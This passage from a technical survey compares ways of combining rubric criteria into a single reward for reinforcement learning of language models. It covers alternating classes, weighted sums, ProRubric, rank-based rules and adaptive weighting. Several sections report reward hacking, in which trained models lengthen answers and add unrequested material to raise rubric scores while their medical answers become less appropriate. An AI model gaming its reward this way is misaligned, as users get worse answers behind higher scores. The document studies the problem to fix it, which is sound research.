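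Xia and colleagues add up standardised class scores instead of alternating between classes, and they use different classes for each domain. For chat, they use instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. They want each class to summarise a family of related criteria and to be fairly independent of the others, and they want the classes together to cover the whole rubric. HealthBench's classes are not always that independent of one another.

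### Why might one class work better than the whole rubric?

It is odd that alternation wins. If the test score is the usual weighted sum, training on that sum optimises the score directly, whereas alternation optimises only a small part of it at a time.

Lan and colleagues explain the gain by the variance of the rewards within a group. They note that more varied rollouts tend to help reinforcement learning, and argue that adding up classes hides some of the variety. The weighted-sum reward $R$ is an average of the class rewards $R_m$:

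$$R=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\beta_m R_m,\qquad \beta_m=\frac{\text{weight of the criteria in class }m}{\text{weight of the whole rubric}}$$

Assume that each class reward has the same variance $\sigma^2$ across responses to a prompt, and that the correlation between any two is at most $\rho$, which is below 1. The variance of a weighted sum is

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\sigma^2\sum_m\beta_m^2+\sigma^2\sum_{i\ne j}\beta_i\beta_j\rho_{ij}$$

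The $\beta_m$ add up to 1, so their squares and cross products together also add up to 1, which means that $\sum_{i\ne j}\beta_i\beta_j=1-\sum_m\beta_m^2$. Replacing every $\rho_{ij}$ with its upper limit $\rho$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)\le\sigma^2\Big(\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_m\beta_m^2\Big)<\sigma^2$$

This is the variance-contraction theorem. With five equally weighted classes and correlations of at most 0.3, the bracket is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the weighted sum has at most 44% of the variance of a single class. If one class has 80% of the weight and the other four have 5% each, the limit rises to about 76%.

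To check this, Lan and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from an untrained Qwen3-4B on all 5,000 conversations. The average variance within a group was 0.10 for the weighted sum, while for single classes it ranged from 0.16 for communication quality to 0.20 for instruction following and context awareness.

The values differ in the direction the theorem predicts, but they are surprisingly high. Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, reached when half are 0 and half are 1, so 0.20 would mean that almost every group splits into very good and very bad responses. The figures would be easier to believe if they were standard deviations. The weighted sum would then have 25% to 39% of the variance of a class, instead of 50% to 63%.

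### Why the shrinkage cancels

The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it doesn't explain the gain. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinkage, just as it cancelled the division by total weight on Prompt A. GSPO and DAPO standardise rewards in the same way, so the theorem doesn't explain their gains either. It could apply to an algorithm that only subtracts the mean.

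High variance is not good in itself. Averaging criteria within a class also lowers variance, so if higher variance were always better, training on a single criterion would be better than training on its class. A judge that tossed a coin for every response would produce a variance of 0.25, higher than that of any class Lan and colleagues measured.

Unequal spreads matter more when they exist before the scores are added up. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes criteria whose graded scores fall in such a narrow range that they barely affect how a group's responses rank. Its remedy is to stretch each criterion's scores within the group before adding them up. The stretching must not move a whole group across the pass threshold, or a group in which every response fails an essential criterion could receive full credit. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation can't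 correct the imbalance, because most of the narrow criterion's contribution has already been lost.

Once the size of the rewards cancels out, alternation can differ from the weighted sum in how it ranks rollouts, how often all rollouts in a group tie, and what the policy learns or forgets from one epoch to the next.

Rollouts 1 and 2 on Prompt A tie under the weighted sum but get different scores in every epoch of the alternating method. However, the alternating method makes ties across a whole group more common. If a class has a single criterion that the policy meets 95% of the time, all 16 rollouts meet it in 44% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. If a weighted sum combined eleven such criteria, all independent, all 16 rollouts would very rarely meet every one.

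Averaging class scores shrinks the real differences between responses, but it shrinks the judge's noise more if the judge makes independent errors on each class. In the example with five equal classes, averaging reduces the variance of the errors to 20%, but it reduces the variance of the real differences only to 44% if the true class scores have correlations of 0.3. The ratio of signal variance to noise variance is then 2.2 times as high for the weighted sum as for a single class. Errors that affect all classes alike, such as a preference for long answers, would not average out. Noise would favour alternation only if it entered after the averaging, because the real differences would then shrink while the noise stayed the same.

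The policy could forget some of what it learned about accuracy by the end of training. If the standard order repeats three times over 15 epochs, the last accuracy epoch is the twelfth. At 125 steps per epoch, the policy then gets no direct feedback on accuracy for the final 375 steps. The penalty that keeps it near the reference model is weak, with a weight of 0.001. If the policy lost some accuracy in this period but made up for it on other classes, the overall test score wouldn't show the loss. The order of the classes affects the results, so the epochs do influence one another. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that the class scores are correlated, but all classes train the same parameters, so order could matter even if the scores were unrelated.

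Another possible cause is that alternation changes the balance between classes. A class with few criteria has little influence on the weighted sum, but alternation gives it a full epoch. If HealthBench's smaller classes are easy to improve, this rebalancing alone could raise the score. Training on a weighted sum that gives each class the same total weight would test this. Picking a random class for every batch would also test it, while keeping the separate rewards and removing most of the forgetting.

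### Prompts without a criterion in the active class

The class reward is undefined when a prompt has no criterion in the active class, because the numerator and denominator are both zero. The trainer can skip such prompts or give every rollout the same reward, but either way the policy learns nothing from them in that epoch. HealthBench's question about a herbal supplement has criteria only for accuracy and context awareness, so the policy would learn nothing from it in three epochs out of five.

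How often this happens depends on how common each class is. The earlier calculation for a batch of 32 used counts from a table by Lan and colleagues, but these appear to be in the wrong rows. Multiplying each class's count by the average length of its text and adding up the results should give the total length of all rubrics, which average 672 tokens. With the counts as printed, the average comes to only 530 tokens. Just one rearrangement of the five counts reproduces the reported averages in both tokens and characters:

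| Class | Conversations, as printed | Conversations, rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1,491 | 4,536 |
| Context awareness | 3,616 | 4,423 |
| Completeness | 2,810 | 3,616 |
| Communication quality | 4,423 | 2,810 |
| Instruction following | 4,536 | 1,491 |

The rearranged counts also fit the training times, since instruction following had by far the shortest epoch. If they are correct, a random batch of 32 conversations would contain about 29 with accuracy criteria and 10 with instruction-following criteria, the reverse of the earlier estimate. Pooling is still justified because even the rarest class occurs in 30% of conversations.

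With alternation, about 70% of prompts therefore contribute nothing during an instruction-following epoch. Over a full cycle of five epochs, about a third of all visits to a prompt are wasted. Alternation still outperformed the weighted sum, and there is no convincing explanation for why.

Negative points cause another problem. The rubric for the emergency physician's question about cardiac arrest has only one completeness criterion, which gives negative points to a response that fails to mention waveform capnography, a way of confirming that a breathing tube is in the right place. In the published formula, the negative weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so a response that makes the mistake would get a reward of 1, and one that avoids it would get 0. HealthBench's own rule leaves negative points out of the denominator, so it would divide by zero here.

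The code may handle such cases differently from the formula. Whole rubrics rarely have this problem because they usually contain enough positive points, but when they are divided into classes, a class is more likely to have only negative points. Wording pitfalls positively, as Gunjal and colleagues do, would avoid the problem.

### What a class name hides

A class such as accuracy still covers very different things, from knowing how deep chest compressions should be in one conversation to giving proportionate advice about a supplement in another. The class average could rise even if the policy got worse at one of them. Pooling accuracy criteria is less harmful than pooling the first criterion of every rubric, because improving factual accuracy is at least a coherent goal. As with raw criteria, the differences in meaning don't distort GRPO's advantages, but they do matter for a running weight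 or the choice of the next class.

The classes also overlap. In the cardiac arrest rubric, one accuracy criterion rewards a response for mentioning waveform capnography, and the completeness criterion deducts points for omitting it, so the same fact counts in both classes. If the code followed the formula literally, the accuracy epoch would train the policy to mention capnography and the completeness epoch would train it not to.

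The supplement question has a similar overlap. Its context-awareness criterion is about asking for helpful information, but a response also fails it if it contains any factual error. An epoch on context awareness would therefore still train accuracy to some extent. This may protect the policy from forgetting, but it also means the epochs separate skills less neatly than you would expect from their names.

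### Methods that could use the same classes

Mapping criteria to shared classes would make most of the methods that failed on raw rubrics usable. Besides the gradient methods and running weights already discussed, a preference vector would need only five entries, SAW could estimate the spread of each class from a whole batch, and GDPO could treat each class as one reward. All of these methods would need a rule for classes with no criteria.

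Lan and colleagues tried none of these, so their experiments can't show whether alternation is a good way to use the classes, or whether the mapping would have helped other methods at least as much.

The closest alternative is to add up the standardised class scores in every step. If the trainer switched classes after each batch and took small steps, the updates over one cycle would be nearly equivalent to using this sum with equal weights. The version from Xia and colleagues ignores the rubric's weights, as alternation does, but the policy gets feedback on every class in each step, so it has less opportunity to forget one. However, the judge has to read the whole rubric. A direct comparison on the same data would show whether training in stages has any benefit besides saving time.

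### Sorting prompts instead of criteria

An earlier approach sorts the prompts into types and gives each type its own fixed objectives. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, start from the observation that one weighting can't suit every prompt. A reward that is 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work well for harmless requests, but it can encourage risky answers to dangerous ones. They sort prompts into five types, either when collecting the data or by asking a language model, and assign each type a reward model and a set of judges:

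| Type of prompt | Reward model | What the judges check |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | Helpfulness | style, needless refusals, factual accuracy |
| Instruction following | Helpfulness | precise requirements, such as the number of paragraphs |
| Mathematics and coding | Helpfulness | correct answers and passing tests |
| Engagement | Predicted user approval | style, needless refusals |
| Harmful intent | Safety | safety violations |

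The collection of judges, called a Mixture of Judges, includes both programs and language models. Their verdicts act as constraints and don't add to the reward. In one version of the method, a response that fails any of its judges gets a reward of zero, whatever its reward model score. Otherwise, its reward is the estimated probability that it is better than a baseline response to the same prompt. These probabilities are comparable across prompts, unlike the reward model's raw scores.

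The trainer computes a separate gradient for each type of prompt and adds the gradients using preset weights, so every type contributes to every update.

Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for 600 steps and compared it with PPO using one reward model for all prompts. The version that gives failed responses zero reward scored higher than PPO on Arena-Hard (31.2 against 24.3) and slightly higher on competition mathematics (0.48 against 0.46). It refused fewer harmless requests (4% against 12%) but violated safety rules slightly more often (5% against 3%).

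The largest difference was in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the model trained with PPO scored 0.006 when the prompt contained no worked examples, while the model trained with the new method scored 0.76. The PPO model could still program, since it scored 0.66 when the prompt included examples.

This collapse provides little evidence about the value of sorting prompts, because coding performance also fell sharply after about 180 steps when Xu and colleagues removed the judges and kept everything else, including the separate types. The judges prevented the collapse, and the comparison with PPO changes the reward models, the judges and the optimiser at once. The optimiser also matters a good deal, since a version with a different optimiser but the same types, judges and reward models scored only 16.8 on Arena-Hard, well below PPO.

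Sorting prompts into types avoids some of the problems with sorting criteria. Every prompt of a given type is scored on all of that type's objectives, apart from those of a few judges. The factual accuracy judge, for example, needs reference facts, so it ran on only two sources of chat prompts. But the method doesn't use criteria written for a single prompt. HealthBench's questions about supplements and cardiac arrest would probably belong to the same type and get the same judges, and none of those judges would check whether a response gives the right compression depth.

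## Which rule should turn a prompt's criterion scores into one reward?

GRPO needs one reward per response, however a developer groups the criteria. A weighted sum can provide that reward for any rubric, so the objections to using one are about what the model learns.

Negative weights need some care first. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of the sum in which a response earns the points of a negative criterion by avoiding the mistake:

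$$r=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,c_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-c_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

This reward always lies between 0 and 1. It would also work for the completeness class in the cardiac arrest rubric, whose only criterion is negative. A response that avoids the mistake gets 1. Under GRPO, the formula gives the same advantages as HealthBench's unclipped points, because the two rewards differ only by a constant offset and a scale factor. Clipping changes the advantages. In the haemophilia case, the response with −3 points mentioned fluids. A response that left them out would have −10 points, but clipping would give both responses 0, so the policy would not learn that the second is worse.

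### One rating for the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation and compare it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the response and the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The trainer then rescales this rating to between 0 and 1. Implicit aggregation removes the need to choose numerical weights, but the rating doesn't show how the judge traded off the criteria.

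Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. They used 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation did best overall on HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Compared with a judge that rated responses without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. They think fixed weights can be brittle but are easier to interpret.

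In their runs on HealthBench's own prompts, ratings without a rubric led to a score of 23.9%, and ratings against a reference answer led to 31.7%. Implicit aggregation reached 35.9% with rubrics a language model wrote from reference answers and 34.8% with the physicians' rubrics. None of these runs used a weighted sum, so they show that a rubric helps but not how best to combine its criteria.

The importance labels made little difference: removing them changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

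### How easy criteria make up for a hard one

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $k$. Under the weighted sum, the expected reward is $\sum_k w_kp_k/\sum_k w_k$. Raising $p_k$ by one percentage point therefore raises the expected reward in proportion to $w_k$, regardless of which other criteria the response meets. A reminder to drink water can carry as many points as the decision to send a patient to hospital, and a model can learn it much faster. A response that misses a critical criterion can also make up the points by meeting easy ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation.

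To test this incentive, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the weighted-sum reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

### Criteria that must hold together

Their method, ProRubric, has a language model sort a prompt's criteria into two to five groups, which they call dimensions, before training starts. In emergency triage, for instance, the groups follow the steps of ruling out dangerous causes, examining the patient and deciding where the patient should go. A response gets the points for a group only if it meets every criterion in it:

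$$R=\frac{\sum_{g}W_g\prod_{k\in g}q_k}{\sum_g W_g},\qquad W_g=\sum_{k\in g}|w_k|$$

Here $q_k$ is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise.

If the verdicts are independent, the gain from raising $p_k$ is the group's share of the total weight times the probability that all the other criteria in the group hold. Suppose a group has five criteria that the policy meets 90% of the time and one that it meets 10% of the time. The probability that the others hold is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, for the hard criterion and 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07, for an easy one. The same increase in $p_k$ therefore raises the expected reward nine times as much for the hard criterion. But if the group had two hard criteria, each would reduce the gain from improving the other.

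ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which the response loses all of the group's points. The judge gives one verdict on the whole paragraph, so the trainer never multiplies separate verdicts, even though the formula is written as a product. The judge might therefore not penalize a small omission that would lower the product of separate verdicts.

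Grouping alone does not make the key recommendation worth more in every response. When the researchers repeated their edits with the original criteria grouped but not rewritten, naming an item no longer raised the reward, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8 points. This is probably because many answers already failed the group and could not lose any more points from it. With ProRubric, the deletion lowered the reward by 2.2 points.

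### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical prompts from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics with roughly 30 criteria per prompt in this domain. Each prompt had eight rollouts, and training ran for 300 steps with three seeds. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then gave each trained model two scores on HealthBench, both based on criteria that were not used in training. Coverage is the usual score on the criteria specific to each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a referral to emergency care is clear or buried in text.

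These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion for appropriateness added | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
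| Original criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", this model's reply was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The reply from the model trained with ProRubric was 5,300 characters long and met both.

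Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and setting the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero didn't help either. If all criteria started with equal weights, this change would have raised the critical criteria's share of the available points from about 14% to 38%.

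Changing the aggregation helped. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost, and asking for one overall rating recovered 10.7. This is strong evidence against summing separate verdicts but weaker evidence for strict conjunction, because implicit aggregation did as well as ProRubric. On the 8-billion-parameter model, implicit aggregation scored slightly higher, at 47.6, than ProRubric at 45.8, while the weighted sum scored 29.5. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group also reached 36.3 on the smaller model. The researchers therefore do not claim that all-or-nothing groups are the better rule.

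Missing criteria also matter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that the earlier *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributed this kind of reversal to rubrics that leave important failures unspecified. The added criterion in the table covers whether a response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Adding it helped the weighted sum almost as much as grouping did, and raised ProRubric to 43.1. But it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so a gain on those criteria is less surprising.

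All the trained models in the table scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so extra material can raise the reward, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters. These runs had no penalty for moving away from the untrained model. With a penalty weight of 0.01, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum. A weight of 0.04 brought both methods close to the untrained model, with little gain in coverage.

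The size of the loss from the weighted sum also depends on the judge. It was 8.2 points instead of 28.1 when the judge was a model from the same family as the training judge, though that model also rated ProRubric higher.

### The exception in science

To compare subjects, the researchers scored responses on four general criteria, including whether the response answers the main request first and avoids unnecessary material. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue after training on the weighted sum, but rose by 16.0 points in writing.

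Changing only the aggregation and keeping the criteria recovered most of the loss in dialogue, but only 30% to 40% of it in medicine. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 points, whether the judge considered the criteria in groups or gave one overall rating. Rewriting the criteria one by one did no better. ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites them, recovered 7.5 points.

The science criteria require things like deriving a threshold energy, which a response can't do just by mentioning the right term. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers. Summing the scores could still reward models for adding correct but unrequested material, which made their answers less focused. The science rubrics were also shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria, and had negative weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

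The weighted sum can do better when the user wants breadth. On ResearchQA, which scores how fully a response covers a research question, it scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. ProRubric had the higher average over seven benchmarks covering all four subjects, 46.9 against 45.6.

### When the judge is surer about some criteria

When the judge returns graded scores, criteria with equal weights can have unequal effects on the reward. A common score is the judge's log-probability of answering "yes" to a criterion minus that of answering "no". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's reward gain, $\Delta_k$, as the average score of responses that truly meet the criterion minus the average score of those that don't. With equal weights, a criterion with a gain of 20 has ten times the effect of one with a gain of 2.

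Let $S_i$ be the number of criteria that response $i$ meets, $\bar\Delta$ the average gain and $Y_{ik}$ the true verdict. The difference between two responses' average scores then splits exactly into three parts:

$$R_i-R_j=\underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{\text{criteria met}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})}_{\text{unequal gains}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residuals}}$$

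The residual $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is how far a score lies from the average for responses with the same true verdict.

The following scores, for two responses to Prompt A, are invented:

| Response | States the interaction correctly | Asks which medicine | Uses plain language | Average | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, asks, technical | 3 | 4 | −12 | −1.67 | 0.33 |
| Wrong, doesn't ask, plain | −5 | −6 | 15 | 1.33 | −2.33 |

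The gains are 8, 10 and 27, with an average of 15. The correct response meets one more criterion, which puts it 5 points ahead. The unequal gains subtract 8 points, and the residuals are zero because each average covers only one response. The correct response therefore ends up 3 points behind, because the judge's confidence was so high on plain language.

Correcting each criterion's scores by dividing them by the criterion's gain made the rewards rank responses less accurately in a test with Mistral-7B as the judge. The test used true labels of whether each response meets each criterion, taken from PointRubric, a dataset introduced in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Exact ranking, the share of groups in which every response that meets more criteria also gets a higher reward, fell from 75.30% to 70.26%.

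Dividing by the gains also enlarges the judge's errors on criteria with small gains. Suppose the gains are 20 and 2, and the judge's error is about 1 point on each criterion. Before the division, a response that is better only on the first criterion leads by 20 points, so errors of this size can't reverse the order. After the division, it leads by 1, and the error on the second criterion alone is about 0.5. Without the division, the second criterion, on which the judge is less reliable, has less influence on the reward. Per-reward normalisation can cause a similar problem with graded scores.

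The researchers' own method, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores without equalising the gains. For each group of responses, it works as follows:

1. It pools the scores on all criteria and sorts them.
2. It splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimises the total distance of the scores from their cluster's median.
3. It raises every score below the low median to that median and lowers every score above the high median to that one.
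4. It averages the clipped scores, using the rubric's weights if there are any.

In the example, the medians are −6 and 4. Clipping changes −12 to −6 and 15 to 4, and the correct response moves ahead. The method needs no labels and carries no information from one prompt to the next, so it works with any rubric.

The researchers tested it by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's writing prompts and evaluating the results on WritingBench, which uses a scale from 10 to 100. The model scored 43.32 before training, 45.83 after training on the raw scores, 48.53 with scores converted to probabilities and 52.24 with Dual-Center Clipping. Results varied little across three seeds. However, the comparison didn't include the usual weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts. The training rubrics also varied little in length, with 31 or 32 criteria each, though their content differed.

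Dual-Center Clipping corrects for the judge's scale but does not stop high scores on some criteria from compensating for low scores on others. Exact ranking with equal weights assumes that the rollout meeting more criteria is the better one. On Prompt A, it would therefore count a ranking as correct if it put rollout 2, which gives the wrong drug advice, above rollout 1.

### Keeping only the order of the responses

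Another way to remove the judge's scale is to keep only the order of the responses on each criterion. Hao Li and colleagues do this in their 2026 method, RLVR² (reinforcement learning with verifiable rubric-based ranking). *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* uses it as a baseline. For each criterion, RLVR² turns the scores into wins, ties and losses between pairs of responses. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a strength so that the difference between two responses' strengths predicts which response wins. Each response's reward is its average strength over all criteria.

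*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies a simpler version. A frozen copy of the initial model compares two rollouts at a time on one criterion, and each rollout's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

The table compares exact ranking on PointRubric and on RubricHub-6, a harder set with 16 criteria and six responses per prompt:

| Method | PointRubric, Mistral-7B judge | RubricHub-6, Mistral-7B judge | PointRubric, Qwen3.6-27B judge | RubricHub-6, Qwen3.6-27B judge |
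|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdicts | 31.41% | 2.30% | 62.83% | 17.17% |
| Raw scores | 75.30% | 14.87% | 84.89% | 36.99% |
| Raw scores, gains equalised | 70.26% | 12.39% | 79.14% | 21.95% |
| RLVR² | 65.95% | 13.81% | 84.65% | 38.76% |
| Dual-Center Clipping | 77.22% | 16.11% | 85.37% | 42.12% |

RLVR² beat the raw scores only with the stronger judge on RubricHub-6. Discarding the size of the differences removes extreme scores, but it also counts a tiny difference as a full win. The measure penalizes yes-or-no verdicts because it counts a tie between unequal responses as a failure. In GRPO, such a tie loses information but doesn't encourage the worse response over the better one. Changing the judge had a larger effect than most changes to the method. With the stronger judge on PointRubric, clipping gained only 0.48 percentage points, or two groups out of 417.

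### The rules on Prompt A

The table below applies these rules to the four rollouts from the worked example. "All jointly" gives a reward of 1 for meeting all three criteria and 0 otherwise. "Two groups" combines the interaction and the question about the medicine, together worth 8 points, and leaves plain language on its own, worth 2.

The rank-based column uses win rates with the rubric's weights and counts a tie as half a win. The judge's rankings are invented for this example but agree with the original verdicts. They put the rollouts in the order 3, 1, 4, 2 on the interaction and 4, 2, 3, 1 on plain language. On asking about the medicine, rollout 2 is best, then 3, and rollouts 1 and 4 tie.

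| Rollout | Weighted sum | All jointly | Two groups | Rank-based | Correct advice required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct, technical, doesn't ask) | −0.17 | −0.58 | −0.91 | −0.75 | 0.30 |
| 2 (wrong, plain, asks) | −0.17 | −0.58 | −0.39 | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| 3 (meets everything) | 1.57 | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.72 | 1.51 |
| 4 (wrong, plain, doesn't ask) | −1.22 | −0.58 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.90 |

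The numbers are GRPO advantages. Every rule ranks rollout 3 first, but the order of the others varies. The two-group and rank-based rules both put rollout 1 last, although it is correct. Under the two-group rule, rollout 1 loses the credit for its correct drug advice because it didn't ask which medicine the user takes. Under the rank-based rule, rollout 4 earns credit for being less wrong than rollout 2 and for having the plainest language.

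Other groupings don't help. Combining the interaction with plain language also puts rollout 2 ahead of rollout 1, and combining the two less important criteria leaves the rollouts tied. A conjunction treats all its criteria the same, so missing the question about the medicine lowers the reward as much as giving wrong advice.

The last column uses a stricter form of the condition considered with GDPO. A response that gets the interaction wrong receives zero reward, and any other response receives its weighted sum. This ranks both correct rollouts first. The failure clauses in ProRubric could have the same effect if each group's clause mentioned wrong drug advice. Lv and colleagues (2026), discussed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, instead mark which criteria depend on others and withhold credit when a prerequisite is unmet. Both approaches require a person or a language model to identify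 the critical criterion for each prompt.

If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, GRPO computes the same advantages from the win-rate rule as from the weighted sum. This is because in a group of $G$ rollouts, each pass scores exactly $G/(2(G-1))$ more than each fail, and this gap is the same for every criterion, however many rollouts pass. A rank-based rule of this kind can make a difference only if the judge gives graded scores or compares rollouts directly.

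### When strict rules leave nothing to learn

Strict rules make it more likely that all rollouts in a group tie. Suppose that the policy meets each criterion 80% of the time and that the criteria are independent:

| Criteria that must all hold | Rollouts that meet them all | Groups of 16 in which none does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 11 | 8.6% | 24% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 83% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 98% |

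Real criteria tend to hold or fail together, so the loss is usually smaller. It was still large for the single-group version of ProRubric, where all eight rollouts got the same reward in 63% to 66% of rollout groups. That version matched the full method on appropriateness, but its coverage was 1.5 points lower.

Splitting the rubric into several groups reduces ties considerably. With 30 criteria in five groups of six, a rollout would complete any given group 26% of the time, and all 16 rollouts would miss it less than 1% of the time. Partial credit should reduce ties further, and in the medical experiments it barely worsened results on either measure.

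Strict rules are also sensitive to judge errors if the trainer combines separate verdicts. If the judge wrongly fails 2% of met criteria, a response that meets all 30 criteria in a rubric would pass them all only 55% of the time. Under the weighted sum, the same errors would lower its average reward to 0.98.

The method in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reduces ties without requiring a response to meet criteria jointly. Item response theory estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of different difficulty, and the method likewise estimates a response's quality from its whole pattern of verdicts. Two responses with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards. Even criteria that give every rollout the same verdict can affect the advantages. Qwen3.5-4B met more criteria when trained with this method than with GRPO on the weighted sum, but for Qwen3.5-2B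 and Llama-3.1-8B the results were about the same.

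## Should training weight go to the criteria the model can currently learn from?

Rubric authors weight each criterion by how much it matters in the finished answer. But with a weighted-sum reward, a criterion influences the policy only if some rollouts in the group meet it and others don't. Several methods therefore shift weight during training toward the criteria the policy can currently learn from.

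### Why saturated and dead criteria cancel

A saturated criterion adds the same amount to every reward in the group. The group mean rises by that amount too, so subtracting the mean removes it. A dead criterion adds nothing to any reward. Let $c_{ik}$ be the verdict on criterion $k$ for rollout $i$, and $p_k$ the share of rollouts that meet it. Then

$$r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)=\frac{1}{\sum_l w_l}\sum_{k\ \text{mixed}}w_k\,(c_{ik}-p_k)$$

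The weights of saturated and dead criteria appear only in the total in front of the sum. The standard deviation contains the same factor, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *RuACT* (2026) points out that no choice of weights can make such a criterion separate the rollouts.

Suppose a rubric has weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the criterion worth 5 is saturated. The weights then affect the advantages only through the ratio of the 3 to the 2, so lowering the 5 to 1 doesn't change any advantage, and neither does doubling both the 3 and the 2.

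### How much weight has no effect

In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (2026), Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI, measured how often criteria cancel. They used 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and their own collection of questions about images. Two models without rubric training, Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 3 12B, generated a group of responses to each prompt, and a judge checked every criterion.

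Depending on the model and the dataset, 17% to 26% of criteria were saturated and 20% to 33% were dead. Together they held 45% to 51% of the weight within their classes. Important criteria were no more useful for training than minor ones. A criterion's weight was almost uncorrelated with the variance of its verdicts, and about half of the highest-weighted criteria had no variance.

The share of saturated and dead criteria can stay high during training. In a medical run with Qwen3-4B and eight rollouts per prompt, *RuACT* counted 35.69% of criteria as saturated and 25.19% as dead. In another set-up, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that when all rollouts in a group tie, the cause is almost always saturated criteria, as the policy improves while the rubric stays fixed.

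The policy may still be able to meet a criterion that every rollout in a group fails. If it meets a criterion 2% of the time, all 16 rollouts fail it in 72% of groups. When *RuACT* drew 64 new samples for criteria that all eight original rollouts had failed, at least one sample met the criterion in 21% of cases.

### How POW3R adjusts the weights

The method that Tyagi and colleagues propose, POW3R, starts from a class-balanced reward. The trainer computes a weighted average within each class and then averages the classes present in the rubric with equal weights. Each criterion's weight $w_k$ also gets a factor $\alpha_k$, which starts at 1. After each epoch, the trainer updates the factors in five steps:

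1. It computes the variance $v_k$ of the verdicts on each criterion across the prompt's rollouts, and from that the spread $g_k=\sqrt{v_k+0.0001}$.
2. It divides $g_k$ by the weighted average spread in the criterion's class, which gives a ratio $\rho_k$.
3. It blends this ratio with 1, so that the target is $0.5+0.5\rho_k$, and clips the result to between 0.67 and 1.5.
4. It moves the factor a fifth of the way from its old value to the target.
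5. It multiplies each weight by its factor and divides by the new total for the class, so every class keeps the same share of the reward.

The lower limit keeps some weight on criteria the policy doesn't currently meet, in case it starts to meet them. The method assumes positive weights, so the trainer rewards responses for avoiding the mistakes described in HealthBench's negative criteria.

Suppose a class contains a saturated criterion with weight 5 and another with weight 3 that half the rollouts meet. Their spreads are about 0.01 and 0.50, and the weighted average is 0.19. The ratios of spread to average are about 0.05 and 2.58, so the targets are 0.53 and 1.79 before clipping and 0.67 and 1.5 after.

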